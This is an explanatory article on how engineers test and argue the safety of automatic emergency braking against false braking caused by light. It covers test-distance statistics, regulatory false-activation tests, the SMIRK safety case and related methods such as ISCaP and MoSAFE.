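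If a car brakes falsely before the end of the test, the system fails. The engineers may have to modify it, and they must begin a new test. They can't just extend the old one, because every extra chance to pass raises the probability that a bad system passes. They could decide in advance to tolerate one false braking event, but the test distance would then be 4.7 million kilometres.

Even a good system could easily fail this test. The chance of driving 3 million kilometres without an event depends on the true event rate as follows.

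| True rate of false braking | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| One per million km (the limit) | 5% |
| One per 2 million km | 22% |
| One per 10 million km | 74% |
| One per 60 million km | 95% |

A manufacturer that wants to be nearly certain of passing therefore needs a system about 60 times better than the criterion. A car with its emergency braking disconnected would pass every time. The standard guards against this by requiring a separate analysis of each hazardous behaviour, so the same system must also meet a criterion for failing to brake.

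### Braking that harms nobody

Most false braking does not end in a crash, and engineers can take this into account. Betschinske and colleagues describe a formula from the standard that divides the tolerable rate of harm by the probability that a false braking leads to harm:

$$R_{\max} = \frac{A}{P(E)\,P(C \mid E)\,P(S \mid C)}$$

$P(E)$ is the probability that the situation is dangerous when the car brakes, for example because another vehicle is close behind. $P(C \mid E)$ is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and $P(S \mid C)$ is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count.

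Suppose someone is close behind in half of all cases, cannot avoid a collision in 40% of those, and half of these collisions are severe enough to count as harm. Then one false braking in ten leads to harm (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1). The tolerable rate of false braking rises to one per 100,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls to about 300,000 kilometres.

A detector alone falls far short of even this easier limit. Driving 100,000 kilometres at 50 km/h takes 2,000 hours, and the invented detector with the five-image rule let through a false pedestrian every 25 minutes. The rest of the software would have to reject nearly all of them.

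The three probabilities are also hard to establish. The complaints about Teslas and Freightliner trucks cannot provide them, because many harmless events go unreported. According to an analysis by Putze and colleagues, cited by Betschinske and colleagues, the probabilities may also depend on the system itself and on each other.

Low sun could create such a dependence, because it may both make a car brake for a shadow and dazzle the driver behind. If that driver then fails to avoid the collision in 80% of cases instead of 40%, one false braking in five does harm instead of one in ten, and the tolerable rate of false braking in low sun is half the rate calculated from the average.

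### Light as a triggering condition

When engineers suspect a particular kind of light of causing false braking, they can measure how often it occurs separately from how the car reacts to it. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) developed this method for missed obstacles in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, and ISO 21448 includes it in an annex. In the paper's example, a car must have fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. It meets this target if there is less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres of road and it fails to brake in time for fewer than one obstacle in 1,000.

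They propose treating false braking in the same way, with a triggering condition in place of the obstacle:

$$\text{rate of false braking} = P(\text{braking} \mid \text{condition}) \times \text{frequency of the condition}$$

Suppose a car meets a low sun ahead and a shadow across the lane once per 1,000 kilometres. To keep false braking below one per 100,000 kilometres, the car must brake falsely in fewer than 1% of these encounters. The distance formula also works for encounters, so showing this with 95% confidence takes $-\ln(0.05)/0.01$, or about 300, encounters without any false braking.

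In ordinary driving, 300 encounters take 300,000 kilometres, the same distance as before, so the method saves effort only if testers can seek out the condition. On tree-lined roads that run west, they might find a suitable shadow every 10 kilometres in the evening and finish after 3,000 kilometres. But these shadows must be a fair sample of those that other drivers will meet, so passing the same tree 300 times would prove little about other trees.

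The frequency of the condition is also an estimate, so it needs a margin of error. Suppose the testers counted 50 encounters in 50,000 kilometres of recorded driving. The true frequency could plausibly be as high as 1.3 per 1,000 kilometres. To remain 95% confident in the final result, they can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the frequency and another 2.5% for the braking rate. The car may then brake in only 0.76% of encounters, and the number of encounters it must pass without braking rises from 300 to about 490.

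The calculation also assigned the entire allowance for false braking to one kind of shadow, but the allowance must also cover steel plates, radar echoes and reflections on wet roads. If ten causes had equal shares, the car could brake in no more than 0.1% of its encounters with the shadow, and showing this would take about 3,000 encounters.

No such calculation covers a condition that is missing from the list. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect hazardous behaviour to come mostly from rare combinations of circumstances. Engineers who understand how the system works may be able to predict some of these combinations. If they can't see into the system, a great deal of testing may be the only way to prepare for them.

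An average can also hide a much higher rate of false braking for some drivers. A commuter who drives west every evening might meet the condition every 20 kilometres rather than every 1,000. At 1% per encounter, the car would brake falsely once per 2,000 kilometres, 50 times as often as the tolerable average. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the average risk to society from the risk in a single scene, and say a manufacturer has to consider both.

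### Clusters, updates and driverless cars

The distance formula assumes that one false braking does not make another more likely. This is doubtful for light, because a bridge that casts a misleading shadow today will probably cast nearly the same one tomorrow. If test cars keep returning to the same places, false braking might come in clusters of five on average. A system at the limit of one false braking per million kilometres would then meet an average of only 0.6 clusters in a test of 3 million kilometres. It would have a 55% chance of meeting none and passing, when that chance should be at most 5%. Varying the routes reduces this problem.

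Software updates cause another problem. Even a small change can alter a system's behaviour considerably, so the kilometres driven with the old version may not count for the new one. A manufacturer that repeated the full test for an update every two months would need its hundred cars for testing all the time.

Manufacturers reduce this burden by recording sensor data on the road and replaying it through each new version of the software. Replay works quite well for false braking, since the recording remains realistic up to the moment the new software would brake. It doesn't work if the manufacturer changes the sensors or where they are mounted. The same should apply to a new exposure control, even though that is only software, because replay cannot recover detail that the camera clipped during recording.

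For cars with more automation, the required distances become impractical. If the benchmark were one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, the formula would require 300 million kilometres of driving, or more than 16 years for the same hundred cars. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, under which it is appropriate to test level 3 systems on the road about as much as today's level 2 systems. At level 2 the driver supervises constantly, while at level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. That much testing could not by itself prove that fatal crashes are so rare.

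### Can testers take a shortcut?

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests, including the two calculations above. One of the more promising is to count how often the car's software wrongly predicts a collision. This must happen before the car brakes falsely, but it is more frequent because most wrong predictions don't lead to braking. If one in 50 does, a limit of one false braking per 100,000 kilometres corresponds to one wrong prediction per 2,000 kilometres, which testers could check in about 6,000 kilometres.

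The weak point is the figure of one in 50, which testers also have to measure. They might use recordings from an earlier model, but only if they can show that false predictions have the same character in both sets of data. Light could easily make the two sets differ. A steady shadow is more likely to lead to braking than a flicker that lasts for two images, so recordings with few sunsets could give too low a figure.

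Extreme value analysis also uses near misses. Testers measure how close the car came to braking falsely each time and extrapolate to the rarer cases in which it would actually brake. In studies of collisions, the method gave results consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving than the standard test needs. However, the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

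Testers could also choose difficult routes and correct for that choice afterwards. If low sun makes up 2% of normal driving but 50% of the test, each false braking in low sun counts as 0.04 of an event. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied such a correction to road tests. A route differs from normal driving in too many other ways to correct for, and a correlation between a route and false braking does not show what caused the braking.

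Changing the statistical method offers only limited help in shortening the test. Sequential testing lets testers evaluate the data continuously and carry on after an event. But at 99% confidence, its shortest possible test is shorter than the ordinary one only if the manufacturer accepts a risk of about 92% that a good system will fail. In Bayesian statistics, testers begin with an assumption about the likely rate and update it with the data. One common starting assumption would cut the required distance from 3 million kilometres to 1.9 million, but only because it favours very low rates. Starting with an assumption that favours no particular rate leaves the distance unchanged. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian methods does not in itself justify a shorter test.

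Redundant sensors can reduce the testing needed if they fail independently. Suppose a camera wrongly predicts a collision once per 100 kilometres, and a lidar wrongly confirms one such prediction in 1,000. If the car brakes only when both agree, it brakes falsely once per 100,000 kilometres, and testers can measure the two sensors' error rates with far less driving than the combined rate would require. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect light to affect only the camera, so assuming independence is reasonable for a shadow on an open road, though not for a pole. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a completely independent second channel for emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

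Simulation and staged scenarios avoid road driving, but there is no accepted way to convert a number of scenarios into an equivalent distance, or to decide when the scenarios cover enough of real traffic. Betschinske and colleagues found that every approach had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and that none could fully replace road tests. This conclusion is more credible because it runs against the interests of Continental, a supplier that funded the work, employs some of the researchers and would benefit from cheaper tests. Betschinske and colleagues consider research on precursors, such as false collision predictions and near misses, particularly important because it also shows how the system behaves when it nearly fails.

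### What regulators test

Regulators do not require millions of kilometres of driving. In the United States, the rule for cars and other light vehicles is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. As of August 2026, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), contains two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like the one that made a Freightliner truck brake. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart.

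In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the car's peak deceleration, so a car that slowed by 17 km/h over two seconds for no reason could still pass.

Neither test includes a pedestrian or anything that resembles one, and both take place only in daylight. The rules also exclude driving toward or away from a low sun, meaning one less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction. The sun is that low for at least an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset. The track must also be free of bridges, overhead signs, and any objects near the lane that are not part of the test, so few shadows are likely to fall on the road. These restrictions make the tests easier to repeat, but they remove most of the lighting conditions that might cause a false pedestrian detection.

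The standard does vary the light in its tests of whether a car brakes for a mannequin representing a pedestrian. Some of those tests take place both in daylight and in near-total darkness, with low beams and with high beams. A manufacturer must therefore show that its cars detect people in the dark, but does not have to show that they avoid false detections in the dark.

Even if the light were varied, the false-activation tests could not measure how often rare events occur. A car that passed ten runs over the steel plate could still brake falsely at up to a quarter of such plates (at 95% confidence). The tests are useful for catching a known, gross weakness, but they cannot establish a rate of one false activation per 100,000 kilometres.

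Manufacturers do not have to comply with Standard 127 until September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. The extension is still a proposal open to comment, although NHTSA titled the announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which cars from model year 2025 had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it has asked for data on false braking and its risks. A manufacturer that makes its detector more sensitive to pass the tests in the dark may get more false braking.

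Many countries outside the United States use UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans. It is meant to keep false braking from becoming so common that drivers switch the system off, and an appendix lists scenarios in which the system should not react. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the original scenarios came from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways, and that nobody had checked whether they suited cars and vans in towns. According to its page *UN R152* (2020), a revised appendix came into force on 30 September 2021 to better assess robustness against false reactions. The page does not mention light, so it is unclear whether any of the revised scenarios varies it.

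The regulation still serves as a model. India's standard, set out in AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2026), refers to it and has its own appendix of false-reaction scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records that in September 2025 France raised false braking with the UN working group responsible for the regulation, after the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. The car manufacturers' representative replied that a driver can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator.

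Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe. Its *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019), which covers emergency braking for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, includes an annex on tests in low ambient light. The 2019 protocol doesn't show what Euro NCAP requires in late 2026, or whether it now tests for false braking.

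## What must the safety case for a pedestrian detector say about light?

A car can pass every American test for false braking without driving toward a low sun, so its manufacturer has to show some other way that the car behaves acceptably in that light. The usual way is a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car brakes for nonexistent pedestrians less than once per million kilometres". Test results and other evidence support the claim, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough.

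### From the car to the detector

Nobody can directly test a claim as broad as "this car is acceptably safe", so engineers divide it into claims narrow enough to test. The claim about the car might rest on one about false braking, which rests on one about false pedestrians in the car's path, which rests on measurements of the detector. If nobody writes a claim about dusk, the claim that the car is safe can be false even when all the narrower claims are true.

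*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. The method's six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification, and the use of the trained network in the full system. Each stage ends with its own argument, and the whole case has 34 parts, from the system description to the test logs.

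SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would reach one in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector examines the latest camera image. When it reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a few simple rules reject impossible cases such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

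SMIRK uses the radar first, so a shadow on a bare road cannot make it brake by itself. The more likely error is that the detector mistakes a real object, such as a traffic cone, for a person. A shadow could still contribute to false braking if it fell across such an object, or if the radar picked up an echo from a steel plate at the same spot.

### Two hazards and their limits

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. They rated the first, a missed pedestrian, as very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated the second, "ghost braking" (an emergency stop with no pedestrian on a collision course), as high in severity, since it can be fatal, and very low in controllability, because the driver would have no chance to counteract it. In the Tesla inquiry, drivers typically overrode the braking, but those cars were slowing under cruise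 control, mostly less sharply than in an emergency stop.

The numerical requirements derived from these hazards apply to objects less than four seconds away. The detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss at most 7% within 50 metres. Within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images (0.1%), a tenth of the lowest rate at which the usual benchmark compares detectors.

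The network that checks for unfamiliar input is an autoencoder. It compresses the image inside the box to about 3% of its size and then reconstructs it. It has learned to reconstruct the people in the training images, so a large error suggests that the box contains something else. SMIRK rejects the detection if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004.

### What the tests found

Separate engineers tested the detector on 208,884 simulated images of figures and shapes that it had not met in training.

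| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| People missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, but adding the autoencoder brought them well below the limit. The autoencoder rejected every basic shape that the detector had mistaken for a person. The 23 false positives that remained within 80 metres were poorly fitted boxes on real people, for whom the car should brake anyway.

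Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false positives but also 2,762 correct detections, about nine for each false positive. It raised the share of sequences with repeated misses to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass against a limit of 3%, but their written requirement is that 99% of sequences have no repeated misses, which allows only 1%.

The test images contained three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections, or 92%. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because his work clothes differed from what it was trained on. Orange sunlight from the side might also make a person look different enough to be rejected. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps treating it as an anomaly, so a moment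 of strange light could make the car ignore a person for the rest of the encounter.

The false-positive rate is misleadingly low because about 97% of the test images contain a person. A detector can also report a nonexistent pedestrian in those images, but in SMIRK's simple scenes the risk is mainly in the other 3%. In an earlier round of tests with cones and spheres, the detector alone had 444 false positives in 105,588 images, or 0.42%. About 430 of them were on the shapes, and only about 4,100 images had no person in them, so the detector reported a pedestrian in roughly one in ten of those.

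Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system. In 13 scenarios with a basic shape on a collision course, SMIRK never braked for the shape, even when they reran the scenarios with speeds and distances randomly varied by up to 10%. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, it always began braking at the first opportunity, and it avoided all but two collisions.

### Extending the case to dusk and low sun

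These results all apply to a narrow operational design domain (ODD). SMIRK is for rural roads with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, clear daytime weather, an overhead sun and headlights off. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so that they could complete a full safety case. Little varied in their images except the figures, the shapes and the clouds, so the results don't show how the detector behaves when the light changes.

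An extension to dusk and low sun would have to revisit every stage of the argument.

| Claim | SMIRK's present support | What dusk and low sun would need |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions are clear | Daytime, overhead sun, headlights off | Ranges for the sun's height, its angle to the road, the brightness of the street and the use of headlights |
| The requirements are sufficient | One false-positive limit for all images | A limit for each range of light, and one on how long a false pedestrian may last |
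| The data are sufficient | Eight human figures and five shapes in one kind of light | The same figures and shapes in every range, plus shadows, glare and reflections with nobody there |
| The training is appropriate | A detection threshold of 0.448, set on daytime images | A check of that threshold in every range |
| The detector meets the requirements | Tests on new figures and shapes | Tests on new shadows and lamps too, with separate results for each range |
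| The full system is safe | 38 scenarios and their random variations | The same scenarios in every range, and drives during which the light fades |

The limits have to apply to each lighting condition separately because an average can hide a high rate in one of them. If 2% of the images had a low sun and the detector produced false positives in 5% of those but in no others, its overall rate would be 0.1%. It would meet a limit of 0.1% even though its rate in low sun was 50 times that limit.

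Borg and colleagues rated the hazard of a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. At dusk or when facing the sun, the driver may not see the person either, so the hazard needs a worse rating in these conditions, where the detector is also likely to miss more people.

The autoencoder would need particular care because its error depends on brightness. If the image inside a box became half as bright and the reconstruction errors shrank in proportion, the mean squared error would fall to a quarter of its value. A traffic cone that scored 0.008 by day, above the fixed limit of 0.004, would then score 0.002 at dusk and pass as familiar. The limit may therefore let through more false detections in dim light. It may also remove more real people in strong light, where harsh contrast could raise the error.

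The hardest part is probably the data. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders to the training set before the detector could distinguish people from basic shapes. Misleading shadows pose the same problem as the bridge railings in the earlier example, because a simulator contains only what someone has thought to add.

### Which ghosts count

Even perfect measurements of a detector's performance in each lighting condition would not show how safe the car is. A safety case might make a top-level claim that the car has fewer than a certain number of crashes per million miles, and a low-level claim that its detector finds 87% of traffic lights. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier templates for safety cases did not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate, and proposes an argument to link them, called ISCaP (Integration Safety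 Case for Perception).

ISCaP counts only errors that can lead to a crash. A false pedestrian 70 metres away for one image is an error by any benchmark, but it may have no effect on the car. Engineers begin with a dangerous driving scenario $S$ and work out which pattern of detection errors $M$ would cause a crash in it. The contribution to the crash rate is

$$P(\text{crash}, M, S) = P(\text{crash} \mid M, S)\;P(M \mid S)\;P(S)$$

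Only the middle factor depends much on the detector. Light enters there, as one of the conditions that make errors more or less likely:

$$P(M \mid S) = \sum_j P(M \mid S, L_j)\;P(L_j \mid S)$$

where $L_j$ is a kind of light, such as low sun ahead. Everything that fits none of the listed conditions goes into a category called nominal.

Salay and colleagues worked through an example in which a lidar detector misses a stopped car ahead. The example can be adapted to a car that brakes for a falsely detected pedestrian. Suppose another car follows 10 metres behind and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The gap closes if the braking car loses 6.7 metres per second, which takes 1.1 seconds at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose also that the detector processes 10 images a second and the tracking software starts following an object after three detections in a row. As in the original example,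 the software drops the object after nine consecutive images without a detection.

If a false detection lasts for $n$ successive images, the car brakes from the third image until nine images after the last. The images are a tenth of a second apart, so the car brakes for $(n + 6)/10$ seconds. Braking is hazardous if it lasts more than 1.1 seconds, so a false detection is hazardous if it lasts for six or more images.

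The tracker's memory makes missed detections less dangerous and false detections more dangerous. In the original example, it meant that the detector had to miss the stopped car in 14 images rather than 5 before a crash was possible. With the ghost, the memory prolongs the braking. If the tracker dropped objects after a single missed image, the ghost would have to last for 14 images instead of 6 to have the same effect.

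The example also gives a more useful measure of the detector than false positives per image. A tester would count the episodes in which a false pedestrian stays in the car's path for at least six images, separately for each kind of light. False pedestrians that appear on the pavement or last for fewer than six images would not count unless other software made the car brake for them.

To calculate $P(M \mid S, L_j)$ from single images, engineers need to know how errors in successive images depend on one another. Salay and colleagues assumed in their example that misses were independent, but they warn that this assumption fails when the cause of a miss persists, such as a car surface that reflects lidar poorly. The assumption also fails for a steady shadow. If a ghost has a 90% chance of recurring in the next image, as in the earlier example, 59% of ghosts last for six images or more.

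Their results also show how scarce data can inflate the calculated risk in a safety case. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary images and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones, so crowding did not appear to make it less reliable. But with only 67 crowded images, the true miss rate in crowded scenes could have been as high as 11%, and a safety case has to use the upper bound. Crowded scenes made up at most 4.3% of driving but contributed 89% of the calculated risk. An engineer with few images of low sun would face the same problem, and could reduce the calculated risk substantially just by collecting more of them.

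### Errors over time

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, extended this work from perception to the rest of the driving software. STEAM, a model of how errors lead to harm, adds to the SOTIF standard the idea that the danger usually comes from a sequence of errors rather than a single one. MoSAFE is a method for finding the dangerous sequences. Engineers start from a hazardous movement of the car and work backwards through the planning software and the tracker, asking at each step which inputs could have produced it. They stop at the neural network, because they can't trace its logic in the same way, and test how often it produces the dangerous sequence.

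In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main example, a car travelling at 54 km/h has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Interruptions in braking totalling less than 1.97 seconds never cause a collision, while those totalling more than 3.57 seconds can cause one with life-threatening injuries. Czarnecki and Kuwajima then adjusted the model to real driving software and ran the software in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that up to 16 missed images would be safe. In the simulator, there were no collisions with 23 missed images, collisions in 17% of runs with 24, and collisions in every run with 27. The prediction was cautious, as it should be, and the simulator results show that a few more missed images can greatly increase the risk of a collision.

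They list unintended hard braking as a hazard but do not model it. Doing so would require assumptions about the following driver's distance and reaction time, which vary more than the car's own brakes. STEAM helps with one complication by separating conditions that affect the sensors from conditions that affect whether an error causes harm. Low sun belongs in both groups because it can affect the sensors and dazzle the driver behind.

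MoSAFE also requires software with separate parts that exchange meaningful data, such as a list of pedestrians. In systems made mainly of neural networks, the parts exchange numbers that people cannot interpret, so engineers cannot say which values would represent a false pedestrian. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that their backward reasoning does not work for such systems.

### Weaknesses of neural networks

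A safety case should also address why a detector might fail in some light. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch describe fourteen such sources of weakness, which they call safety concerns. These fall into four groups: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the characteristics of neural networks, and the methods of evaluating them. They recommend starting from these sources because the same wrong output can have different causes that need different remedies. For instance, more training images will not help much if the camera has clipped the details that would identify a pole.

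Three concerns in the first group apply directly to light. Engineers cannot describe the operating conditions in full, because the details of illumination, colour and texture combine in practically endless ways. Any collection of images will miss some conditions, and rare ones may matter as much as common ones if they are dangerous enough. Conditions also change after the detector is trained. New street lamps or a new glass building can change the light on a road that the test cars covered thoroughly.

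ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, gives guidance on such problems. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, it covers how to derive safety requirements for AI components, how good and complete their data must be, and how to limit the effects of their failures. It complements the SOTIF standard. Engineers could use MoSAFE to determine the largest acceptable rate of six-image ghosts, and the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 would help them show that the detector stays below it.

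Some parts of the camera system may never receive this scrutiny. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. More serious hazards receive one of four safety levels. The mildest are labelled QM, for quality management, which imposes no special safety requirements because a malfunction would not create enough risk to need them. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that engineers often take this label to mean that a component cannot be dangerous, even though a component that works as designed can still misinterpret a scene.

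Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, give the example of a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception component rated QM wrongly classifies a road as suitable, and the driver lets go while the car still needs steering. The researchers rate the possible injuries as severe, so the SOTIF standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk. They assume for discussion that this risk is too high, so the example supports their reasoning about the standards but does not measure a real danger. Their list of components often rated QM includes the units that process images before detection. These units can alter brightness and contrast, and so affect which shadows reach the detector with a human outline.

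### Can tests in listed light cover all light?

SMIRK's detector must perform as required in all situations within its operational design domain (ODD). That is ambitious for a single overhead sun, and much more so for a car that drives at all hours. Engineers can test only a finite number of lighting conditions, and they disagree about what those tests establish.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima are more optimistic. They propose dividing the operating conditions into classes, measuring the rate of dangerous errors in each, and adding up the rates, weighted by how often each class occurs. The SOTIF standard asks engineers to identify triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always possible or necessary. To prove that a shadow caused a false detection, an engineer would need an image that was identical except for the shadow, whereas bounding the rate of false detections on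 sunny evenings requires only enough sunny evenings. If test drives sample those evenings fairly, they will include strange shadows that nobody has listed, about as often as customers encounter them.

The concerns that Abrecht and colleagues describe apply to the words "sample fairly". Test cars drive on certain roads in certain months, and engineers often choose conditions because they are easy to describe. The number of classes also grows quickly. Six heights of the sun, eight directions, four kinds of cloud and three states of the road surface make 576 classes. To show with 95% confidence that false positives occur in fewer than 0.1% of images in each class, engineers need about 3,000 images per class, each from a separate scene, even if the detector produces no false positives. All 576 classes together need about 1.7 million scenes, and they don't yet account for street lamps or tunnels.

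Under the statistical approach, rare classes of light need less precision because they contribute little to the average risk. A kind of light that occurs in 0.01% of images could produce false positives in 10% of those images and still use up only a hundredth of the overall limit. But that limit does little to protect a driver whose daily route has that light.

Light that fits no listed class is harder to deal with. ISCaP treats it as nominal, so a strange reflection falls into the same category as ordinary noon light. Salay and colleagues recognise this and suggest separating truly ordinary conditions from the remaining unlisted ones. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a rough idea of how common those remaining conditions are. If engineers sort 10,000 randomly chosen scenes by their light and find 50 kinds that occur exactly once, the chance that the next scene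 has a kind they have never recorded is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The result depends on how finely they sort the scenes, so it is only a rough guide, but it is better than assuming that the chance is zero.

Tests under a listed set of light conditions can therefore support a claim about how often the detector errs, provided that the sample resembles the driving that customers will do, but they can't show that it works in all light. If the safety case depends on the detector working in all light, the developer has to restrict the light conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself or add other protection.

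### Narrower conditions, monitors and reports from the road

Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention restricting the ODD as one remedy when a detector makes too many errors in some conditions. This remedy suits a low sun because a car can calculate the sun's position from the date, the time and its location, without using the camera. Cloud, glare from windows and the light at a tunnel exit are harder to predict. An emergency braking system that switches off whenever the sun is low and ahead will cause no ghost braking then, but it also won't protect anyone at a time when drivers themselves see badly. A driverless car can slow down or avoid the road instead.

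A monitor could detect unsuitable light that a calendar cannot predict. Borg and colleagues came close to having one. Their first autoencoder examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it could not tell basic shapes from people, because such objects took up too little of the image, so they replaced it with the version that examines only the detected box. A car driven at dusk would benefit from both versions, since they do different jobs.

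The safety case would then also need evidence about the monitor. Suppose unlisted light occurs in 0.5% of driving and produces a ghost in 2% of the images taken in it. If the monitor recognises 90% of this light and the car responds safely, the contribution to the overall false-positive rate falls from 0.01% to 0.001%. How the car responds matters as much as whether the monitor recognises the light. When SMIRK rejects an unfamiliar image, it leaves the braking to the driver, which prevents the car from stopping for a ghost but also means it won't brake automatically for a real pedestrian.

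The SOTIF standard also requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after release, to check their earlier estimates of risk and to find new dangers. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 30 kilometres a day covers 3 million kilometres daily, the distance that a hundred test cars needed 60 days to drive in the earlier example. To help identify errors caused by light, the cars have to record the camera image, the detector's output and the exposure whenever they brake unexpectedly. Records made only when a car brakes would not reveal missed pedestrians.

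Manufacturers can collect evidence from the fleet only after customers have taken the risk, and some of it takes months to obtain. In northern countries, a car that goes on sale in April will not be driven in the low sun of a December rush hour for eight months, however many kilometres the fleet covers in the summer. A manufacturer could keep a restriction on low-sun operation until the fleet has recorded a winter of those conditions with the new detector running but not controlling the brakes.
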